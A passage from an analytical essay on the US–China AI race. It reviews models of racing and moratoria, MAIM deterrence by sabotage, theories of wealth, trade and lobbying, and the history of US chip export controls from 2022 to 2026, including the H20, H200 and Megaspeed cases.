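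A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Now suppose one state has a large lead, with a 95% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It can pause regardless of what its rival does, but the weaker state will race as long as C is below about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. The paper calls this situation subversion. It undercuts the idea that a big American lead would make everyone safer, since the United States might slow down while China takes more risks.

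The model also shows how much worse than defeat a catastrophe has to be to deter racing. When W is 1, a state that loses without a catastrophe gets a payoff of zero, so a C of zero means that human extinction is no worse than domination by the rival. A government that cared only about its own state's survival might see the two that way, and the model predicts that it would race.

But this result depends on Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a pause only slows the contest, leaving each state with a 50% chance of eventual defeat. If a moratorium lasted and a government valued parity as much as victory, pausing together would be worth 1 and racing alone at most about 0.69. The government should then hold back as long as its rival did, even if C were zero. A defensive realist could therefore support a permanent moratorium on grounds of national survival alone. Supporting a temporary one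 would require leaders to think that a catastrophe was much worse than losing.

The authors think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show whether any government has reached the threshold. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The authors acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single actor and has only one round of decisions, so it leaves out elections and the chance to respond when a rival breaks a promise.

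A moratorium would also reveal more about governments' priorities than a race does, because a government that stopped its companies would give up both wealth and a chance to gain power over its rival for the sake of safety. Survival and the pursuit of relative power would then require different policies, although realists usually expect them to require the same ones.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments could restrain each other without much trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI before it succeeds. They might begin with a cyberattack that spoils the training of a new model and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to seek dominance.

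MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of an attack before a rival finishes its project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike the United States and China, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

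Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated how likely MAIM is to work in practice:

- There is a 70% chance that Chinese leaders would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave China almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that they would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
- If they did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

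Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but even if each step is more likely than not, all three happening together is fairly unlikely.

Detection is a major difficulty. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence. They could also miss a better algorithm that needed few extra chips. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models.

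Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5% of suspicious projects are real bids, and analysts identify 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so both sides might watch each other with growing paranoia. An earlier critique by Mazarr and two colleagues, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argues that a government loses its AI programme whether it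 gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a government only if it fears some further loss, such as a war.

Security is also a problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that a rival government's spies and saboteurs couldn't get in.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the attempt to build superintelligence, not from MAIM. Governments will spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, they argue, so it is better to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. In their view, the limits do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. A small act of sabotage could also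 warn a rival before anyone used missiles.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis questioned whether rivals could stop dangerous progress in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, AI takes months or years, not days, to improve itself into superintelligence.

Their reply is fairly persuasive about escalation, because an unmanaged race could be just as dangerous. It is weaker on detection. They want transparency and inspections to reduce mistakes, so a stable version of MAIM would depend on verification much as a moratorium would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also expect deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. They accept that deterrence could still give safety research more time.

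Mazarr would prefer the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making American AI more resilient. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. It could create another security dilemma, because an underground data centre that protects its owner from attack also lets the owner race without fear of sabotage. Mazarr thinks this danger is manageable because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a state could seize control. If progress were sudden, his strategy would be much riskier.

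### Restraint as a grand strategy

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently in *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They want the United States to have fewer military commitments abroad and use less economic coercion, but not to slow down AI. They favour lighter regulation, cheap energy and heavy investment in chips, data and computing centres.

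Lonergan and Jensen argue from defensive realism. In their view, the United States is already very secure because of its favourable position and its nuclear weapons, so a Chinese lead would matter only if it became large enough to threaten the American homeland. They do not think China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat, and they conclude that the United States can concentrate on prosperity, which they describe as choosing butter over guns.

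They also think economic coercion could backfire. China controls 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. A trade conflict could cut American companies off from materials they need to build AI. They consider it safer to secure supplies through diplomacy and partnerships with other countries.

This strategy is sensible if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI. If Katzke and Futerman's assumptions are right, the strategy would leave the most serious dangers in place, because American companies would still be moving quickly towards superintelligence. Lonergan and Jensen mention the risk of a catastrophic arms race but do not explain how lighter regulation would avoid it. Their strategy also provides little evidence about whether survival outranks prosperity, since they believe the same investments serve both.

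### The racers' reply

Someone who favours racing can accept that this is a trust dilemma and still want to race. Mutual restraint is stable in a trust dilemma, but so is a mutual race, and American officials cannot reach the better outcome alone. They need good evidence that China is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman think such evidence would be available. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work because of the inspection problem Vaynman and Volpe described. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres, and they think governments could ban it without disrupting the wider economy.

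Advocates of racing have a strong answer to this. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and these companies also sell their models to the public. The same firms, and often the same models, could be central to both the civilian economy and a bid for superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to examine valuable commercial work, and a ban would cost much more than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Katzke and Futerman also admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make violations harder to detect.

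Leaders may not believe in the danger either, and in the moratorium model one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose American officials put the harm from a catastrophe at 1 and Chinese officials put it at 5. The United States will race whatever China does. Chinese officials would prefer a mutual pause, but once they expect the United States to race, their best reply is to race too.

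Rendall and his co-authors give some reason to think the American government is sceptical. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A leader who didn't believe in superintelligence at all would have no reason to race for it. The race is hardest to prevent when leaders believe superintelligence would bring dominance but not that they could lose control of it.

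## The argument that economic gain and domestic interests guide AI policy

The arguments for and against racing both assume that a government puts its survival first, but some explanations of AI policy do not need that assumption. Some scholars think a government becomes powerful mainly by making its country rich, so it seldom has to choose between power and wealth. Others think trade can restrain a rival or give a government leverage over it. Still others focus on the domestic companies and officials who shape policy for their own reasons.

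### Wealth as the route to power

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a theory of how general-purpose technologies help one great power overtake another. These technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, keep improving, and most industries can eventually use them. Other scholars focus on "leading sectors", new industries that earn very high profits for the country that invents them until others catch up. Ding thinks the larger gains come later, when ordinary businesses throughout the economy change how they work. That takes decades, so a country that invents a technology can lose to one that is better at diffusing it through the economy.

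Suppose country A invents a technology and builds a new industry around it that adds 2% to its economy. Country B imports the technology and uses it to raise output by 10% in industries that make up 60% of its economy. B's economy grows by 6%, three times as much as A's.

Ding's best example is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. If leading sectors had decided the outcome, Germany would have been more likely to overtake Britain, because its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and its universities led in chemistry.

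Ding attributes the American success largely to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. British engineers had invented many of the early ones. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, first for firearms, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Each new industry could hire mechanics who had learned the methods in an older one. American colleges also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers in a common body of knowledge, and manufacturers adopted standard sizes for parts such as screws. Britain relied more on apprenticeships, which taught the habits of a particular workshop. Ding calls the schools, standards and professional bodies that spread a technology "skill infrastructure".

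Under this theory, a government should train many competent engineers and help hospitals, small manufacturers and government offices use AI. These policies make a country richer now and more powerful later, so a government that accepted the theory would see little conflict between prosperity and power in its domestic policy.

Prosperity and the balance of power conflict again when a state exports the technology. If diffusion makes countries powerful, chips that help Chinese factories adopt AI add to China's power even if no army ever uses them. Mearsheimer, who calls economic might the foundation of military might, could use Ding's theory to argue for broader export controls than the present ones. But the theory also suggests a counterargument, that a rival's progress depends heavily on its own schools and companies, which export controls do not restrict.

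Ding told a podcast by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book is about how new technology could have made Britain the leader in productivity, and that it does not offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. Turning productivity into military power is a further step, which governments can delay. In 1914, for example, the United States had the most productive economy in the world but a small army.

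How a government treats other countries could show whether it follows Ding or fears a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares military and economic ideas of winning. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from third countries, because smugglers might pass chips to the rival and spies might break into the data centres. The essay likens a race for economic supremacy to a race to secure oil. A government in that kind of race has more reason to sell widely, and to spend extra money on adoption instead of a slightly better model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that governments have not yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The absence of these measures fits an economic contest better than a military one, though it also fits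 governments that fear a decisive advantage but think it is many years away.

A realist would reply that diffusion is slow. Machine tools took about half a century to spread from armouries to car factories, and a war over Taiwan could come much sooner. If AI let one state disarm another within a few years, having better engineering colleges would not protect the second state. Ding's theory is therefore a good guide if AI's effects arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did, but not if they arrive all at once.

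### Trade and the fear of losing it

Liberals expect trade to keep the peace, while realists think that reliance on imports can make conflict more likely. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay by the political scientist Jack Snyder, considerable evidence supports both claims. The essay reviews Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which tries to explain when each claim holds. Copeland argues that leaders give more weight to how much they expect to trade in the future than to how much they trade today.

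Suppose a country gains 100 from trade while it lasts but loses 50 if its partner cuts off the imports its factories have come to rely on. If its leaders think there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, they value the relationship at 85. At 30%, they value it at −5. If they also think a war to seize the supplies they need would be worth a net 10, they will keep the peace as long as they put the chance of continued trade above 40%. The amount of trade today is the same in every case, so we can't use it to predict their choice.

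Expectations are hard to measure, and Copeland relies mainly on 40 conflicts among great powers rather than trade statistics. Japan's attack in 1941, after the American oil embargo, is the kind of case his theory explains well.

Copeland's theory is less opposed to realism than it may appear. Hu (2021), in a Chinese review of Copeland's book, notes that the theory rests on neorealist foundations and assumes that states mainly want to maximise their security, not their welfare. In Copeland's account, states trade because it makes them stronger, and they turn hostile when they expect to lose that strength. A state that puts survival first can therefore act for decades as if it cared only about money.

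Copeland's theory and Mearsheimer's predict different behaviour when expectations change but the balance of power does not. If the American government credibly promised China ten years of access to some class of chips, Copeland would expect Chinese policy to soften. Mearsheimer would expect no lasting change, since China would still be a great power facing another one. Such a promise is hard to make credible under anarchy. After the American reversals on chip sales in 2025, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that no American permission is secure.

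A realist can also argue that Copeland has mistaken an effect for a cause. American officials restrict trade with China because China has become powerful, so Chinese leaders' gloomy expectations about trade follow from the balance of power. This is a fair account of the period since 2017, but it works less well for the previous 25 years of engagement, when China was growing fast and both governments expected more trade.

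### Weaponized interdependence

States can also use trade as a weapon. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that globalisation has given a few states unusual power over others because so much of the world's business passes through a small number of hubs. These hubs formed without anyone planning them. Banks, for example, joined the messaging service that other banks already used because it was cheaper and reached more customers, and each new member made the service harder to avoid. Most of the hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States.

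A government with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways:

- It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Britain had this advantage before 1914, when the City of London financed and insured much of the world's trade and British planners could see where strategic goods were going.
- It can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. When President Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. The threat was serious because those companies needed the global financial network.

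A government that owns the hub of a network also needs laws and agencies that let it control how the hub is used. The United States and its allies can both monitor financial messages and cut a country's banks off from the messaging system. On the internet, the American government can make companies hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that another country be excluded.

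Farrell and Newman compare their theory to neorealism because both explain states' behaviour by a structure that nobody chose, though the two theories differ on what that structure consists of. Realists expect a government to press hardest on its most dangerous rival, while Farrell and Newman expect it to press where it controls a hub and has the legal power to use it. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by looking at how the United States treats dangerous rivals that use no American hub and harmless countries that do. Realists reply that hubs determine only which form of pressure a state uses, and that fear of a rival still determines whether it applies any.

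Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument, because a buyer who is cut off can go elsewhere. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is much closer to a hub. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML makes TSMC's most advanced machines. The United States has considerable power over this chain, but that power depends partly on the Taiwanese and Dutch governments.

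### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, have argued that continuing to sell chips to China is the way to keep this power. Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that export controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while Chinese companies developed their own chips. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided".

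Two months later the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*), meaning the combination of chips and software that AI developers build on. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips usually write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving to a Huawei chip can mean rewriting and retesting much of their work. Lutnick added that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, with the aim of staying one step ahead of what Chinese companies could make themselves.

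Quartz reported that the vast majority of China's most advanced AI data centres still relied on Nvidia at the time. Close to 40 newly announced projects were going to use a total of more than 115,000 of Nvidia's high-end chips.

Lutnick's case combines two benefits of selling to China. First, when Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses customers, so it earns less and gets less practice. This benefit requires no threat, but it lasts only as long as the sales do. Second, the American government gains leverage because it can threaten to stop the sales unless China does what the government wants. To use that leverage, it must be prepared to end the sales and lose the first benefit.

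Critics reply that dependence is useful only if the seller controls supply. Suppose Chinese companies do 100 units of work on American chips. A cutoff would lose them all 100 if they had no alternative, but only 30 if domestic chips could do 70% of the work, so the threat would be much weaker. Lutnick himself said that the Chinese are "more than capable of building their own". If they are, a cutoff would not hurt them much, and if they aren't, the sale gives them compute they could not otherwise get. Selling a chip is therefore least dangerous when China can nearly match it, but that is also when the sale provides the least leverage.

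Chips also differ from oil, the usual example of a commodity that gives its seller power. A country burns the oil it buys and soon needs more, but a chip keeps working. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, so it has 500,000 in use. A year after the seller stops supplying them, the company still has 400,000. The threat of a cutoff is more serious if the company's needs are growing quickly. If it needs twice as much compute by the end of that year, it will be 600,000 chips short.

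The buyer can also refuse the trade. Farrell and Newman think established networks are hard to leave because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time, but the Chinese government can order them to move. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which cites the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, and the authorities told the country's technology companies to stop ordering the chip. Copeland's theory would predict a similar response even without the insult, because Lutnick had said on television that the trade was meant to make China dependent.

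The evidence is less clear on whether the controls themselves have made China less dependent. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that Chinese companies adapted by using permitted chips, better software and models that need less compute. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia could make the H20 on a scale no Chinese competitor could match. If the committee is right, a ban would leave Chinese companies with much less compute for several years, however hard they try to replace it. Huawei's very small share of chip production in 2026 supports the committee's claim.

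Selling is therefore a weak way to gain leverage and a somewhat better way to hold back Huawei. A realist government could sell for the second reason. If refusing to sell would strengthen a Chinese supplier, selling might be better for the balance of power, much as Lieshout's objection about what happens after a refusal implies. A government with this aim would watch Chinese production closely, raise the limit only as Huawei improved, and stop selling whenever Chinese companies could no longer make something comparable, whereas a government that wanted revenue would sell whatever China was willing to buy. Allowing the H20 is consistent with either motive, so it does not show which one the government had.

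### Who inside the state decides

Nvidia said it could have sold $8 billion of H20 chips in a single quarter if the government had not stopped it, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). The administration reversed its decision after President Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Washington. Any harm to American security was uncertain and would be spread across some 340 million people, very few of whom lobby Congress about chips. A company with billions at stake has a much stronger incentive to press its case than any individual citizen, even if the public stands to lose more in total.

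In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) blamed the administration's decision on chip sales to China on a wish "to pad one company's bottom line". She opposed the sale with a realist argument, that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' armed forces, and compared it to President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material.

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, make a more general case against treating states as single actors. They argue that the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union each depend on internal features, such as constitutional powers and legal institutions, whereas many scholars explain technology policy by threats and relative power. The same external threat can therefore lead different governments to adopt different policies.

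Companies can also influence what governments see as a threat. In a 2026 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China since 2017, and what policies they sought each time. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one co-author, describes the work and cites congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, company submissions and government contracts.

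The pattern began soon after China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned at a Senate hearing on a privacy scandal that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests argued that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

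According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American intelligence officials in 2017 for billions of dollars in public money, saying that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that Anthropic and Google also described AI as a contest between countries in their submissions.

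The most telling finding is that US chip policy changed with the administration, even though both administrations said they were racing China. Under President Biden, people who thought AGI might come soon and decide the contest had influence in the White House and at nearby think tanks, and policy concentrated on denying China chips. President Trump's advisers had close ties to a different group of investors and companies, and several doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and the Trump administration exported chips to win the race.

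This is good evidence that the balance of power did not dictate the policy, because that balance changed much less than the policy did. It doesn't show that profit dictated the policy. The Biden officials included people who had worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and they seem to have believed what they said. A foundation then called Open Philanthropy funded two of the think tanks around them and had close links with Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In both administrations, beliefs and business interests were present in the same networks, so it is hard to separate their influence using a history of who said what.

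*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a more systematic study of political language, has the same limit. It is a thematic analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, a method in which researchers label recurring ideas in the transcripts and group them into themes. In one theme, "AI nationalism", speakers tied AI to American innovation, business and democracy. The study traces this language to realist ideas that justified American policy in the Cold War, and argues that this language left little room for criticism.

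Participants in the hearings never agreed on a definition of AI, but one of them valued it at $14 quadrillion or more. The study concludes that they relied on shared beliefs in place of evidence. It also treats AI's future capabilities as hype, a view that already looks dated given models like Mythos. Its analysis of the language may still be right, but hearings show only what people were willing to say in public. To show that talk of a race changes policy, a study would need cases where officials voted or spent differently because of it.

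*AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes the industry's shift from avoiding regulation to winning direct investment, subsidies and export controls, all in the name of the national interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, the companies would build at nearly the same speed even if China fell far behind. Realists would expect the American government, at least, to relax in that case.

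### How realists answer

Mearsheimer accepts that domestic politics sometimes decides a case, so individual examples of lobbying do little to weaken his argument. To refute him, critics would need to show that companies regularly win when officials believe a serious loss of security is at stake. The H20 decision is not such a case, because Lutnick maintained that the chip was too weak to matter.

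Realists can also point to what officials said in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report by the news outlet Axios about background conversations with Biden's senior staff. The staff had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but Axios found them unusually blunt that nothing mattered more than keeping China from getting ahead. They were still talking to journalists, though they had less reason to perform than at a Senate hearing.

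Governments can punish companies too. Segal says the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran at the same time. Segal concludes that it is not yet settled whether companies or the state will govern AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concedes that companies currently have the strongest motivation to build powerful AI, but still treats the state as the actor that matters. The Defense Department has signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the paper says ties between government and companies could become closer.

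The best realist answer is that the lobbying works because officials fear China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who is critical of the AI race narrative, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If officials cared mainly about prosperity, lobbyists would not bother to bring up China. They do so because they expect fear of a rival to persuade officials when a promise of jobs would not.

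This answer is convincing about how officials rank security and prosperity, but it leaves room for companies to have a large influence on policy. If a company can present its project as a matter of national survival, officials who sincerely put security first may do what the company wants. OpenAI could use the threat from China to ask for looser copyright rules, Anthropic to ask for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia to ask for permission to sell.

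## US controls on AI chip sales to China

Selling AI chips to China makes American companies richer but gives a rival more compute, so US policy on these sales is a better test than most AI policies of whether states put power above prosperity. The policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and the government's reasons for loosening it are as informative as its reasons for tightening it.

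### The first controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, expressed a concern for relative gains more directly than officials usually do. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but for advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The Commerce Department acted on this policy on 7 October 2022 with rules that stopped sales to China of high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. According to Becher, the aim was to keep cutting-edge processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. The rules covered chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia therefore designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, which made them legal to sell there with little loss of calculating speed.

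In October 2023 the department closed that gap. It dropped the test of data exchange and relied mainly on "total processing performance", which combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the processing performance of the H100, Nvidia's leading product at the time, but had faster memory. Fast memory is very important for running a finished model, so the official score understated the H20's usefulness.

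Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, provided the best ones stayed with the United States and its allies. The administration thus allowed some sales even though it wanted the largest possible lead. A state that put power strictly first would allow such sales only if its officials thought the weaker chips added nothing to Chinese power, and that belief is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's goal.

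In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the later controls.

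### Stopping and releasing the H20

By then the Trump administration had tightened a different control. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would require a licence, and sales stopped at once. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, to Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. In August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the payment depended on an agreement with the companies, and Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put it into effect. The arrangement earned very little. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

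The chip and the balance of power changed little between April and July. A theory that explains policy by the distribution of power can account for either the ban or its reversal, but it can't by itself explain why one followed the other within three months. Becher points to intense lobbying by Huang. Trade talks with China during those months may have mattered more.

### Approving the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20, so the nearly 580,000 H200s that the Commerce Department eventually licensed would match about 3.9 million H20s. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended selling the H20 on the grounds that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but that argument is much weaker for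 the H200.

The Commerce Department set out the conditions in a rule in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and sales to China could not delay American orders. For each approved product, the total processing performance sold to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought. The government collected its 25% through an import tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

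The cap on volume shows some concern for relative gains, since a government that cared only about revenue would have had no obvious reason to set one. If American customers buy 1,000,000 H200s, Chinese customers can buy at most 500,000, so the American side stays ahead in new chips of that type. But a government seeking as large a lead as possible would have allowed no sales, leaving the Chinese side with none of these chips.

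In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026), Bonnie Jenkins, who was responsible for arms control at the State Department under Biden, argues that the Trump administration cannot claim to be winning the AI race while giving China the tools to catch up. She is right that the two aims conflict. But a government that gives one aim more weight would still pursue both, and Jenkins herself says the United States has tried to balance them for decades.

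Few of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale reached China. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) reports that shipments there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter for which it had published results, because Beijing had restricted purchases. The harm to US security was therefore much smaller than the licences allowed. Some American officials may have expected this, since the Chinese authorities had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. If so, their approval of the sales is weaker evidence that they were willing to take a security risk than it would be if they had been certain the sales would go ahead.

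### Megaspeed

Chinese companies could also obtain compute without a licence, by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US prosecutors are investigating whether it diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The October 2023 controls blocked sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Megaspeed grew under them. Three weeks after the controls, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers or experience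 and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers could ship them without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. The US government did not blacklist the company for another 17 months.

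### Bessent against Lutnick

That delay reportedly led to an unusually open quarrel in the Trump administration. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting in the White House Situation Room just after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. The department denies that the two men had this conversation.

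According to the same sources, security officials had pressed Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a memo on the problem, which Lutnick received in May 2026. The sources say Lutnick resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Bessent made part of the complaint publicly on 13 November. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that he said his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months.

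In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, so whether it exceeds that limit depends on which measure Bessent had in mind. A year after the H200 decision, the administration still had no single public account of where it set the limit.

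Trump himself seemed undecided. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a Washington Post report that he had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions, and that each time Lutnick had objected that they would start a trade war. On 16 November, Trump told reporters that acting could cause "a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides.

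If the reports about Lutnick are accurate, they are the best evidence in the chip dispute against strict priority. Officials had a written warning of a security risk, so they knew about the conflict. They left the risk in place for about a year because they feared a trade war, which could hurt the whole country. However, the sources may have been acting on a grudge, since Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since both sought the Treasury post. A trade war could also endanger security, so even a government that ranked security first might hesitate. Firmer evidence comes from the public record, where Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year.

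### New curbs before the Shenzhen summit

On 15 November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced a new rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

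The rule took effect on 19 November and made three main changes:

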